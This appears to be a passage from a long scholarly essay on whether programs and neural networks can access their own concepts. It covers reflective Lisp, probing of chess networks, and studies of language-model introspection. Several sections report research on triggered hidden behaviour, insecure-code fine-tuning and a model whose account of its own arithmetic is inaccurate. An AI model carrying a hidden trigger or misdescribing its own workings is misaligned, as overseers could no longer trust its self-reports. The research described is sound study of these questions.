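AM could read its definitions, but that is different from reading the state of a computation in progress. Brian Cantwell Smith designed 3-Lisp, a version of Lisp that lets a program read this state, and described it in his 1982 doctoral thesis at MIT. In 3-Lisp, a programmer can write a "reflective" procedure. When the program calls it, the procedure receives the expression the program was working on, the current values of all the names in use, and a representation of what the program was going to do with the result.

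Suppose a 3-Lisp program is listing a knight's moves and reaches the name "knight", which has no value. An ordinary program would stop with an error, but a reflective procedure could search the names in use, find the pair (1, 2) under another name, assign it to "knight" and let the original computation continue. It could also replace the pair with (1, 3) halfway through the list.

Smith required the connection to work in both directions, so that the representation matches the program's current state and changing the representation changes what the program does. A log of past errors meets at most the first condition, since editing the log does not alter what happened. A reflective procedure is itself a computation that another reflective procedure could examine, and so on without end. Smith accepted this infinite series of levels in principle, but in practice the computer creates a level only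 when a program needs it. This avoids the regress that Sloman saw in having a monitor for every monitor.

In 3-Lisp, a reflective procedure could inspect even a move generator with eight fixed instructions. It could take the instructions apart, collect the numbers in them and detect that each pair consists of a 1 and a 2. But someone would have to write that analysis, while the second chess program gets the pair in one step. The two programs therefore differ on Kirsh's measure of explicitness, which is how quickly a system can retrieve and use information, even though every instruction is readable.

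### Bryson on complete access

A program's ability to read everything about itself may not be very impressive. In *Crude, Cheesy, Second-Rate Consciousness*, Bryson (2008) recalls a conversation with other researchers who thought consciousness was a special kind of self-knowledge, an awareness of what one is thinking. She objected that computer programs have "perfect access to all their internal states". A debugger, the tool programmers use to find mistakes, can report which instruction a program is executing and every value in its memory. If such access were enough for consciousness, ordinary software would be conscious, which most people find hard to accept.

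Bryson repeats the point in a later paper, *A Role for Consciousness in Action Selection* (2012), where she describes present machines as having "effectively unlimited self knowledge". Her example is Google, which has many searchable representations of itself and treats itself like any other company. She concludes that self-awareness is neither necessary nor sufficient for consciousness.

One reply is that a debugger gives only the programmer access to the definitions. If someone opens the first chess program in a debugger, all eight knight instructions appear on the screen, but the program plays as before and none of its routines can examine them. A programmer can read almost everything in a computer's memory this way. For a definition to be an object of processing, the program's own operations must read it. They also need a way to identify what they read, because a complete copy of the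 program's memory would contain a 1 and a 2 in thousands of places, and only a few of these would relate to knights.

Bryson anticipates part of this reply, since she says that a program can answer such questions if someone sets it up correctly. The second chess program is set up this way for the knight, and few people would call it conscious. Her conclusion therefore still holds, although "perfect access" overstates what most programs have.

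Bryson's own proposal also requires a bottleneck, where many processes run at once and something selects one of them for special treatment that helps the system decide what to do. The selected item normally also enters a memory of recent events. She suggests that some robots that talk with people and pick objects from a table already meet these conditions crudely. In the later paper, she argues that a machine needs this kind of attention only if it has to learn and cannot learn about everything at once.

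Bryson is writing about consciousness, but selection also separates attending to a concept from merely having access to it. The second chess program could examine the definition of every piece before each move with almost no computation, so it doesn't need to pick out the knight. AM, by contrast, had to select particular concepts for several kinds of further processing. It kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or generalising its definition, ranked them by how promising they seemed, and spent a limited amount of time on the highest. This is a simple form of attending to a concept, although Bryson's conditions require tasks to run at the same time, and AM's waited in a queue.

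### Whether the program understands its definition

The second chess program is a proof by construction that a system can use a concept, reason about it and alter it without having a model of itself. The first program generates the same moves, so playing correctly is not enough to make the definition available. The second program's definition is available because the program stores the rule once, in a format that both the move generator and the reasoning routine can read.

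The second program's derivation depends on the pair and the formula for colours. It doesn't depend on the English word "knight", though a critic may say that the program still doesn't understand what a knight is. In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), McDermott criticized programmers for a related mistake, giving a routine a name like UNDERSTAND and then believing that it understands. He advised them to call it G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone. If a programmer renames "knight" to "G0034" throughout the second program, the derivation goes through exactly as before.

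The renaming also keeps readers from crediting the program with what people know about knights, for instance that they have horses' heads or that beginners find them confusing. G0034 is connected to knights through the move generator, which uses it to move those pieces in actual games. Whether that connection and a few inferences amount to understanding depends on how much understanding requires, and building more programs of this kind will not settle how much that is. The critic also has a fair point about who did the work, because the programmer chose the format, supplied the formula for colours and decided that colour was worth asking about.

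Nobody decides where a trained neural network stores its rules. A network that learns chess could store the knight's move as something like eight separate instructions, as one representation that several later computations use, or as a mixture of the two. All of these could produce the same legal moves, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out which it has learned.

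## Concepts found inside chess-playing neural networks

Researchers can test whether a trained chess network has a particular concept by training one probe on the network's activations and another of the same kind on a control, such as the raw board description or the activations of a network with random weights. If the control probe does just as well, the result doesn't show that the network learned the concept. If the probe on the trained network does better, researchers can alter the activations along that probe's direction and check whether the network's moves change as expected.

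### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. A separate search procedure explores possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. The designers built part of the knight's move into the network's output, which has 73 entries for each square, one for each way a piece can leave it. Eight of these entries are for knight moves, but the network still had to learn when a knight move is good.

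In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) searched AlphaZero's neural network for concepts that human players use. They treated a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. The "bishop pair", for example, is 1 if the player to move has bishops on both colours and 0 otherwise. They took scores for king safety, mobility and threats from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and wrote 116 further functions themselves.

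Each of the network's 20 layers produces 16,384 activations. For every concept and layer, and for copies of the network saved at different points in training, the researchers trained a probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games. A penalty kept most of the probe's weights at zero, so that it could not do much computing of its own. They then scored its predictions on 30,000 other positions. For concepts with a range of values, the score was

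r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the concept's true value, ĉ the probe's prediction and c̄ the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

For many concepts, probes scored poorly both on the board description and on the untrained network. Scores began to climb after about 32,000 of the million training steps. In the trained network, they typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. From step 64,000 onwards, the score for Stockfish's overall evaluation was above 0.75 after ten layers. Probes for whether the opponent threatened checkmate in one move kept improving through the later layers, which suggests that the network computes at least one move ahead without the search.

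The journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), compares these results with the program's play. When the researchers predicted *v* from differences in piece counts alone, the weights approached the piece values in chess primers after 128,000 steps. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, one of the paper's authors, studied games between saved versions before he saw the other results. He judged that the version from step 16,000 had a crude grasp of what pieces are worth and that the version from step 32,000 had a solid one. The later version won all 100 games between them.

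The network's concepts did not match Stockfish's exactly. The probe's most extreme errors included twelve positions that it rated much better for White than Stockfish did, and in all twelve White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such a capture because its search follows exchanges to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so it would be useful for its network to account for the capture. A probe trained on Stockfish's definition of a concept can therefore score well even when the network uses a somewhat different definition.

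### Information that the network may not use

A probe might also score highly by detecting information that plays no part in choosing moves, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes establish only correlation. For example, a probe could recover Stockfish's score for the imbalance between the two sides' pieces from early layers but not from the last one, and that score contributed almost nothing to predictions of *v*. The network might use it in an intermediate calculation and then discard it, or it might be a by-product of other calculations.

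The remedy is to intervene, but changing the board position often changes several concepts at once. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a pinned queen, which cannot move without exposing its king to check. Moving the queen out of danger also changes other things about the position. Altering the network's activations avoids this problem, but it may produce patterns that never occur in ordinary play, and the network's response to them may be meaningless.

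### A network that reads only game records

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, intervened in this way on a network that never receives a description of the board. He trained small transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, to predict the next character in 16 million game records from the website Lichess, written as strings such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", where "N" stands for a knight. Nobody gave the models the rules, yet 99.8% of the larger model's moves were legal. In a sample of 100 games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn, so the model was not replaying memorised games.

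Karvonen trained probes to identify each square as empty or as holding one of the twelve kinds of piece. The probes were right 99.6% of the time on the larger model and 74.7% of the time on a copy with random weights. The second figure is high partly because at least half the squares are always empty. The gap between the two figures is the evidence that the model had learned to keep track of the board.

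He used separate probes for White's and Black's turns because earlier work had found that a model playing the board game Othello represents pieces as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. Someone looking only for "white knight" might miss a concept that the model has.

To test whether the model uses its representation of the board, Karvonen chose a piece the model was about to move in each of 5,000 positions, such as a pawn on c2. He subtracted the probe's vector for "my pawn on c2" from the activations and left the game record unchanged. He then sampled five moves from the model and checked whether they would be legal on a board without that pawn. The intervention raised the share of legal moves from 40.5% to 92.0%. Without it, the illegal moves were usually moves of the missing piece.

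Deleting the c2 pawn from the model's representation of the board changed how the model moved its other pieces, rather than only suppressing moves by that pawn. This is expected if all its moves depend on the same representation. On the real board, where the pawn was still on c2, the share of legal moves fell from 99.9% to 85.4%, partly because the model moved other pieces onto that square. At most 8% of its moves were illegal on the altered board, which lacked the pawn, so at least 6.6% were legal only if the pawn was gone. However, the deletion affected more than the c2 pawn, since it also made the model's representation of other pawns less distinct.

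The models had also learned to estimate the players' skill, which the game records did not state. Karvonen computed a "skill vector" by subtracting the average activations in games between weak players from those in games between strong players. He tested its effect in games against Stockfish's weakest setting that began with 20 random moves, which may have led the model to predict weak play. Adding the vector raised the larger model's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. Merely damaging the network would be very unlikely to more than double its win rate.

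These interventions answer the objection that probes may find information the model doesn't use, at least for the board and for skill. They do not show how the model represents the rule for a knight's move. Deleting a pawn changes the model's representation of one position, but the rule may lie in the weights that turn a represented board into moves. Later studies have come closer by finding components tied to particular pieces. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), Jenner and colleagues found piece-specific attention heads in Leela, an open chess network, and Litman found a single head in the small network Maia-3 that suppresses "aimless" knight moves. That head affects how the network plays its knights, but it may not contain a general rule about them.

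Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, replaced Leela's layers with sparse approximations, in which few units are active at once. They combined these with interventions to trace the tactical considerations behind its moves. Even a computation that influences play may not decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that a chess network's learned preferences can override its look-ahead. So a concept may not matter in every position, even if intervening on it changes moves in some.

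### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues could find only concepts they already knew how to define. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead searched for concepts that human players might lack. They used AlphaZero's search, which compares the continuation it rates best with others it rates lower. They reasoned that if a plan aims at something, the positions along the better continuation should contain more of it. They looked for a vector *v* whose dot product with the activations, v · z, was higher at each step of the best continuation than at the same step of a worse one. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the comparison. Of the vectors that met this condition, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total absolute value, which favours vectors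 with few non-zero entries.

This produced many candidate concepts, so Schut and colleagues tested whether another network could learn from them. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Training on a concept's own examples helped much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games. Passing this filter does not show that no human has ever used the concept, and Schut and colleagues concede that novelty in chess is partly a matter of judgement.

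Each of four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to find AlphaZero's move in puzzles drawn from three or four concepts. They studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, then attempted new puzzles from the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the continuations and 24 of 51 afterward. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

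In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed his bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreated the bishop to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter of Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

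Four players are too few to establish much, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They also note that the lesson may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves in general. The grandmasters had no comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games, which would have helped to rule this out. We can also be less certain that AlphaZero uses the new concepts than that it uses some familiar ones. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, tested whether AlphaZero uses concepts by amplifying their vectors, but the concepts tested were themes that people had labelled in chess puzzles.

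AlphaZero contributed only its usual moves and evaluations to the lessons. The researchers devised the search for vectors, chose the layers, applied the filters and selected the puzzles. Their method doesn't describe concepts in words, so they wrote the descriptions themselves and warned that these might be incomplete. The players saw no labels and had to work out the ideas from examples. People made the concept something to study and teach, and no operation in AlphaZero picked out its vector or compared it with another.

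### What the networks' own operations can read

Probes and interventions give the investigator, not necessarily the network, access to the network's concepts. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes this point about a network that plays Othello, and it also applies to chess. A researcher who reads king safety from AlphaZero's activations is like a programmer who reads a chess program's knight instructions in a debugger.

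AlphaZero's search has much less access to the network than the researcher does. It receives the move probabilities and *v*, but not the activations. If an exposed king lowers *v*, the search tends to avoid the position, but it cannot distinguish an exposed king from a lost pawn that lowers *v* by the same amount. The network's later layers do receive the activations, and some of them might process king safety flexibly. A probe's score cannot show whether they do, because it would be equally high if they responded to king safety in one fixed way.

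Karvonen's deletion experiment shows somewhat more, because a single change affected how the model treated both the missing pawn and the pieces that could now use its square. Several computations evidently use the same representation of the board. The model can therefore use the content "there is a pawn on c2" with modest flexibility, although it can only continue a game record.

It is hard to test whether these networks can examine the concepts they use. A hand-written program that stores the knight's move as data can accept a changed move and keep playing. AlphaZero's input has places for the pieces, repeated positions, castling rights and move counts, but none for a new rule, so there is no way to tell it that the knight now leaps one square further. The lack of evidence that it can examine its concepts is therefore only weak evidence that it can't. AlphaZero plausibly uses concepts that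 none of its other operations can examine, but the experiments do not prove this.

### Networks that play and explain

A language model can at least be asked about its moves, and several recent projects combine play with commentary. This commentary can be fluent but inaccurate. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) describes a way to check it by splitting each comment into separate claims and, where possible, testing each claim with chess software. This can catch a false claim that a knight attacks the queen, but even a true claim about the knight may have had nothing to do with why the system chose its move.

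*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) ties commentary more closely to the network's own evaluation. Its system, LLAMIA, pairs a language model with an agent that does not use language. One version wrote a paragraph about a move when internal features for king safety, pawn structure or the coordination of pieces changed abruptly, and a single clause when they did not. Another version wrote more when the overall evaluation changed sharply. The length of the commentary therefore depends on changes inside the system, but this does not show that the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the move.

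A network that both plays chess and explains its moves, like the one in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), does not necessarily use the same representations for both, because it could explain its moves with separate representations learned from chess books. An experimenter could test this by altering the activations that represent king safety, without changing the board, and checking whether the network both chose a defensive move and explained that its king was exposed.

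## Tests that compare what language models do with what they say they do

An experimenter can compare a language model's behavior with its own description of that behavior without examining its internals. She first establishes that the model applies a certain rule by testing it on many cases, including unusual ones where a similar rule would give different answers. She then asks the model to state the rule and checks whether the statement predicts its answers.

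A model may state a rule correctly without having access to the rule it applies. It may be repeating a statement it has read or, if its earlier answers are still in the conversation, it may have inferred the rule from them, as an outside observer could. To exclude both possibilities, the experimenter must use a rule that the model has never read and ask for it when none of the model's answers are in view.

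### A causal definition of introspection

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose that a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report. They apply this definition to two reports by Gemini, Google's language model.

In one test, Gemini wrote a six-line poem about elephants and an account of how it had composed the poem. The account included brainstorming, picturing the savanna and reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini cannot read anything aloud, and Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was imitating what human writers say about their work.

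The other report concerned temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. If *z_i* is the network's score for token *i*, the probability of picking that token at temperature *T* is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

so a low temperature favours the likeliest tokens and a high one gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. The network never receives *T* as an input. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5 it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At 1.5 it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". It was not always right, but Comșa and Shanahan count the accurate answers as a minimal kind of introspection, because the temperature shaped the sentence and the sentence led to the answer.

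Anyone else who read the sentence could have given the same answer. Comșa and Shanahan accept this, since they do not require a system to know its own states in a way that others cannot. Their definition excludes imitation but allows inference from outputs. For a model to have access to its own concept, the representation it uses to sort cases must also influence its statement directly, not just through answers that others could read.

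### Rules that models follow but do not state

In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) tested models on simple rules about strings of five words, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". Each model saw labelled examples and had to label a new string. To find out whether it had learned the intended rule or only a similar one, the researchers altered some strings, for instance by misspelling a word, translating it or changing its case.

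Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, by training it further on a narrow set of examples. For ten rules, it then correctly labelled over 90% of both ordinary and altered strings, but it failed in all 200 attempts to put the rules into words. The researchers next trained it on correct explanations of nine of the rules and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each rule. It still never stated seven of the ten. It did better when choosing between two explanations, beating chance on nine rules after similar training, but it might have been picking whichever explanation looked more like the examples.

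GPT-3 appeared to use a rule it could not state, but it may just have been poor at describing patterns. The prompt that asked for the rule also contained labelled examples, so a person who had never applied the rule could have worked it out by reading them. Stating the rule therefore required no access to GPT-3's own workings.

GPT-4, a later model that Sherburn and colleagues did not fine-tune, correctly stated about 72% of the rules in the three categories it applied best. The same feature of the test weakens this result, because GPT-4 could have inferred the rules from the examples. Sherburn and colleagues therefore treat a correct statement as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful self-explanation. They also note that a model whose answers fit "contains 'lizard'" might be using "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", since nobody would think to test the invented word. OpenAI has since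 replaced both models, so these scores are poor evidence about current systems.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared a model's statements with something they could measure directly. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence. For pairs of sentences that differ slightly, only one of them grammatical, they computed

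ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

which is positive if the model is more likely to produce the first sentence. They also asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and computed a similar score, ΔMeta, from the probabilities of its possible answers. If a model answers by consulting the knowledge it uses to produce sentences, the two scores should rise and fall together.

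The 21 open models that Song and colleagues tested mostly preferred the grammatical sentence on both measures. But when pairs on which nearly every model agreed were excluded, the correlation between a model's two scores on the remaining 294 pairs never exceeded .25. Song and colleagues then checked whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than those of other models, some of which differed from it only in the random numbers that started their training. After accounting for how similar the models were, they found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better. The result was the same when models had to choose the next word in a text, even if the text was nonsense with no correct continuation.

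The lack of a special advantage is not decisive evidence against a model's answers being a readout of its own probabilities. If they were a readout with random errors added, their correlation with another model's probabilities would equal their correlation with the first model's probabilities, multiplied by the correlation between the two models' probabilities. This cross-model correlation would fall steadily as the models became less alike, with no extra jump for the model itself. The size of the correlations is stronger evidence against a readout. They were weak even within a single model, and on average only about .03 lower for unrelated models. A readout should have produced a larger drop, unless the unrelated models had very similar probabilities. The models' probabilities and answers both evidently reflect a good deal of knowledge about grammar, but the answers seem to draw on partly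 separate knowledge.

In both studies the experimenters could catch a wrong statement by comparing it with the model's answers. That comparison can't reveal the error when the statement describes a different method that gives the same answers. Researchers at Anthropic found such a case in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route through the network estimates the sum, while another determines its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The model combines the two to get 95. When asked how it did this, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

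That method predicts the model's answers perfectly, so the researchers could not show that the description was wrong by checking sums and had to look inside the network. The description does not meet Comșa and Shanahan's definition, for the same reason that the story about the elephant poem doesn't. The model probably learned the description from people explaining their own arithmetic.

### Functions learned from examples alone

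In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict the outputs of 19 simple functions, such as x + 14 or the remainder when x is divided by 2. Each function had a random six-letter name, and the training examples gave its outputs for particular inputs but never its definition, so the model had no definition to copy. The researchers then asked the model what each function computed, without including any examples in the prompt.

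GPT-3.5 could write a correct definition for most of the simple functions. It could also find the input that produces a given output, although it had been trained only to compute outputs from inputs. It handled unfamiliar constants, as in x + 883, but did poorly on functions that combine multiplication and addition. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers measured how often it gave the same definition for a function with a different name.

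In a related task, the model learned only the distances between known cities and a hidden city, such as Paris, labeled "City 50337". It then named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time on average.

When asked the question, the model might have recalled some training examples and inferred the function from them, as an outside observer could. Treutlein and colleagues think this unlikely, because GPT-3.5 did worse on the same questions when they put up to 200 examples in the prompt instead of training it on them. They conclude that it probably learned the function itself during training.

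The model may still have learned a procedure for computing the function and, separately, an association between the function's name and a definition. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) investigated what training changes in such cases. They trained Google's open model Gemma 3 with an adapter, a small set of extra weights whose output is added to that of the original weights, which stay unchanged. When the adapter was in a single layer, its output lay along nearly the same direction whatever the text, even in a passage about the battle of Trafalgar.

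They then replaced the adapter with a single vector, which they added to the activations wherever the function's name appeared. They trained the vector only on inputs and outputs, but it also enabled the model to define the function. Their explanation is that the original model already has a representation of the function, or of the city, which many of its operations can use, and that the vector connects the new name to that representation, so the model can calculate with it, describe it or recall facts about it.

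This is good evidence that a single change can affect both what a model does with a concept and what it says about it, as expected if both depend on the same representation. What the vector represents is less clear. The vector bore little resemblance to the obvious candidate, the difference between the activations for the real name and those for the code name. Training from another random starting point also produced a noticeably different vector.

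How training stores what a model learns may also affect whether the model can define it. When Wang and colleagues put adapters in every layer instead of one, the model gave almost no correct definitions, perhaps because it had fitted the training examples too closely. Similarly, only one of the two hand-written chess programs kept its knight rule where another routine could read it.

If this explanation is right, the model connected a new name to a concept it could already put into words, rather than learning to describe a new skill as Karmiloff-Smith thought children do. A harder test would use a rule the model could learn to apply but could not easily build from concepts it already had.

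### Habits and preferences acquired in training

Models can also describe habits they acquired in training. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on choices between a safe option and a risky one, without labelling either. A model that had learned to choose the risky option described itself as risk-seeking. Other models learned to write insecure code and said their code was insecure.

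Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated these experiments with the smallest possible adapter in a single layer. Such an adapter has one list of weights, *a*, that reads the layer's input *x*, and another, *b*, that determines its output. Leaving out a scaling factor, it adds

(a · x) b

so the input can change how much it adds but never the line along which it adds it. This was enough for the models to describe themselves correctly in all their answers about risk and 85% of those about code. It also worked, less reliably, in a game where the model tries to make another player say a secret word. Replacing the adapter with a fixed vector gave similar results.

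These answers could have a simple explanation that involves no self-knowledge. Wang and colleagues found that the direction their model had learned for safe choices pointed towards words such as "cautious" and "lowering". Adding a vector in that direction makes the model favour safe options and also makes words about safety more likely in its answers. Bozoukov and colleagues asked their model, among other questions, to say in one word whether it preferred risk or safety. A model pushed towards the concept of risk might well answer "risk", much as Claude called itself the Golden Gate Bridge when researchers amplified the direction for the bridge.

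Asking the model about other people would help distinguish the two explanations. If the concept of risk is merely active in the model, the model should also tend to describe other people as risk-seeking. Even if it did, the experiment would be relevant to whether models have access to their concepts, because the same representation would be influencing both the model's choices and what it says. But the model would not need to represent the preference as its own.

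Bozoukov and colleagues found no general direction for self-description. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were almost at right angles, and a vector for one had little effect on answers about the other. The researchers suggest that models may adopt separate "self-aware personas" in different settings instead of having one sense of themselves, but this does not follow from the geometry. A general ability to describe its habits could lie in a model's original weights, which the adapter leaves unchanged. The vectors would then differ only because risk and insecure code are different things to describe.

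A habit that depends on a condition is apparently harder to report. Wang and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 to choose risky options only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. It did this almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but it was worse than the untrained model at reporting whether it had such a trigger. Betley and colleagues got better results on the same task, so models can sometimes report a trigger. Still, Gemma used the trigger to sort prompts and could not say that it did so. This is a better example of a model using something it cannot state than GPT-3's rules, since the same model described its unconditional preferences quite well.

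"Risk" is a single familiar word, which makes it easy for a model to hit on. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report something much more specific. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice, for instance Macbeth choosing between condos. Each character weighed five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area, using random weights between −100 and 100. A character always chose the option *o* with the higher total

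Σ_i w_i o_i

where *o_i* is the option's normalised value on attribute *i* and *w_i* is the weight. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without ever showing them the weights.

The researchers used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights each model had learned to apply. They also asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute, using separate conversations so that it could not see its own choices. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not learned the characters' preferences, the correlations were .10 and −.01. A model could not have guessed preferences such as Macbeth's liking for low ceilings from common sense, or copied them from a text.

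The reports were still rough, since a correlation of .54 means that the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the learned ones. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the others. The correlations rose to .74 and .75, close to the roughly .80 that is the best result they know of for people. Training also improved reports about characters whose preferences the models had never learned from examples, from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o. This result is weaker evidence of access, because those preferences came from the models' general knowledge, and another model might have predicted them too.

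Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect. Training a model on Macbeth's choices may also lead it to describe Macbeth's preferences correctly, without any process that examines how it chooses. Under Comșa and Shanahan's definition, the report is introspective if the learned weights themselves influence it, but not if training produced the choices and the report separately, so that they share a cause but neither causes the other. An experimenter could test this by altering whatever represents the weight for ceiling height and checking whether the choices and the report change together. Experiments that swap information inside a model use the same logic.

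### Predicting an answer before giving it

If a model has special access to itself, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to answer questions about their own replies, such as what the second character of their reply to a given prompt would be. The models predicted their own replies better than other models did, even though the other models had been trained on the same facts about those replies. Song and colleagues object that the other models may have been too different for a fair comparison, because a model might predict a similar model just as well as it predicts itself.

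Even if the advantage is real, it may come from self-simulation, in which the model works out its reply internally and then reads off the second character. Its failures fit this explanation. It did no better than guessing the most common answer for some properties of long replies, which it probably could not work out in advance. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether hints would sway them, and the training did not clearly improve their scores on a broader test of self-knowledge.

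Self-simulation satisfies Comșa and Shanahan's definition because the state that would produce the reply also causes the prediction. But it gives the model access to a rule's results, not to the rule itself. The chess program with eight fixed instructions could predict its knight moves the same way, by calling its own move generator. Plunkett and colleagues therefore asked about weights instead of choices. Even so, a model that could silently simulate enough choices might be able to estimate the weights from them.

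### Correct definitions that models misapply

A model can also state a definition correctly and fail to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) names this failure after the sham villages that Prince Potemkin is said to have built. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. When asked to fill in a missing word in a poem with that scheme, it supplies one that doesn't rhyme, then correctly judges that the word doesn't rhyme.

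Mancoridis and colleagues tested several models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time, but even then they often failed to recognise, produce or edit examples of them. The researchers argue that exams designed for people can therefore mislead when given to models, which can go wrong in ways that no student would. A student who can define a concept and answer a few questions about it has usually understood it, because people tend to misunderstand things in a limited number of ways.

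This doesn't show that the models had a second, incorrect definition, because applying a concept often takes other abilities too. To complete an ABAB poem, a model must find a word that both makes sense and rhymes, and text made of tokens contains only indirect information about how words sound. GPT-4o correctly judged its own word, which suggests that it could use the concept to judge a poem but not to write one. The person who sorts distributors by shape is different, because she never uses the definition she recites.

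The same uncertainty arises when a language model recites the rules of chess and then plays illegal moves. If it moves a knight from f3 to h5, it may be misapplying the rule, or it may have lost track of the game and represent the knight on g3. Karvonen caused illegal moves by deleting a pawn from a network's representation of the board. An experimenter can separate the two causes by giving the model a board with only a knight on it and asking for every square the knight can reach. A model that answers correctly but plays illegal moves in long games is probably losing track of the position rather than misapplying the rule.

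It also matters whether the model moves immediately or reasons in writing first. If it writes down the rule for the knight and then works through the eight possibilities, it is using the recited definition, and changing a number in the written rule should change the moves. A model that moves immediately may use a different method, as Claude did when it added 36 and 59. Working from the written rule could make all the model's moves legal without giving it any access to the method it uses when it writes nothing down.

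## Experiments that alter the information a language model uses or reports

Altering a representation inside a language model can show whether the model's behaviour and its statements depend on the same representation. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a large set of such experiments on Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one, Claude read a Spanish passage, and the researchers replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". Claude then answered that the passage was in French, but when it had to continue the text, it wrote fluent Spanish.

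What this result means depends on which representation the researchers changed and how they found it.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues looked for representations that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. A slight change to the residual stream at one layer and one position in the text passes through the remaining layers and alters the last layer's activations at that position and later ones. This alters the model's scores for possible next tokens. If the change is small enough, its effect on the last layer is roughly proportional to its size, and a table of derivatives called a Jacobian matrix describes that effect. Each entry is how much one number in the last layer changes per unit change in one number at the earlier layer.

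The Jacobian for a single text reflects both what an activation generally disposes the model to say and what the model happens to be doing with it there. To isolate the general disposition, the researchers averaged over positions and over a thousand varied texts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is that position or any later one. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, puts this average in place of all the layers after ℓ:

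lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the fixed matrix that converts the last layer's activations into token scores, *norm* is the model's usual rescaling of its activations, and *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor Claude's answer, "8".

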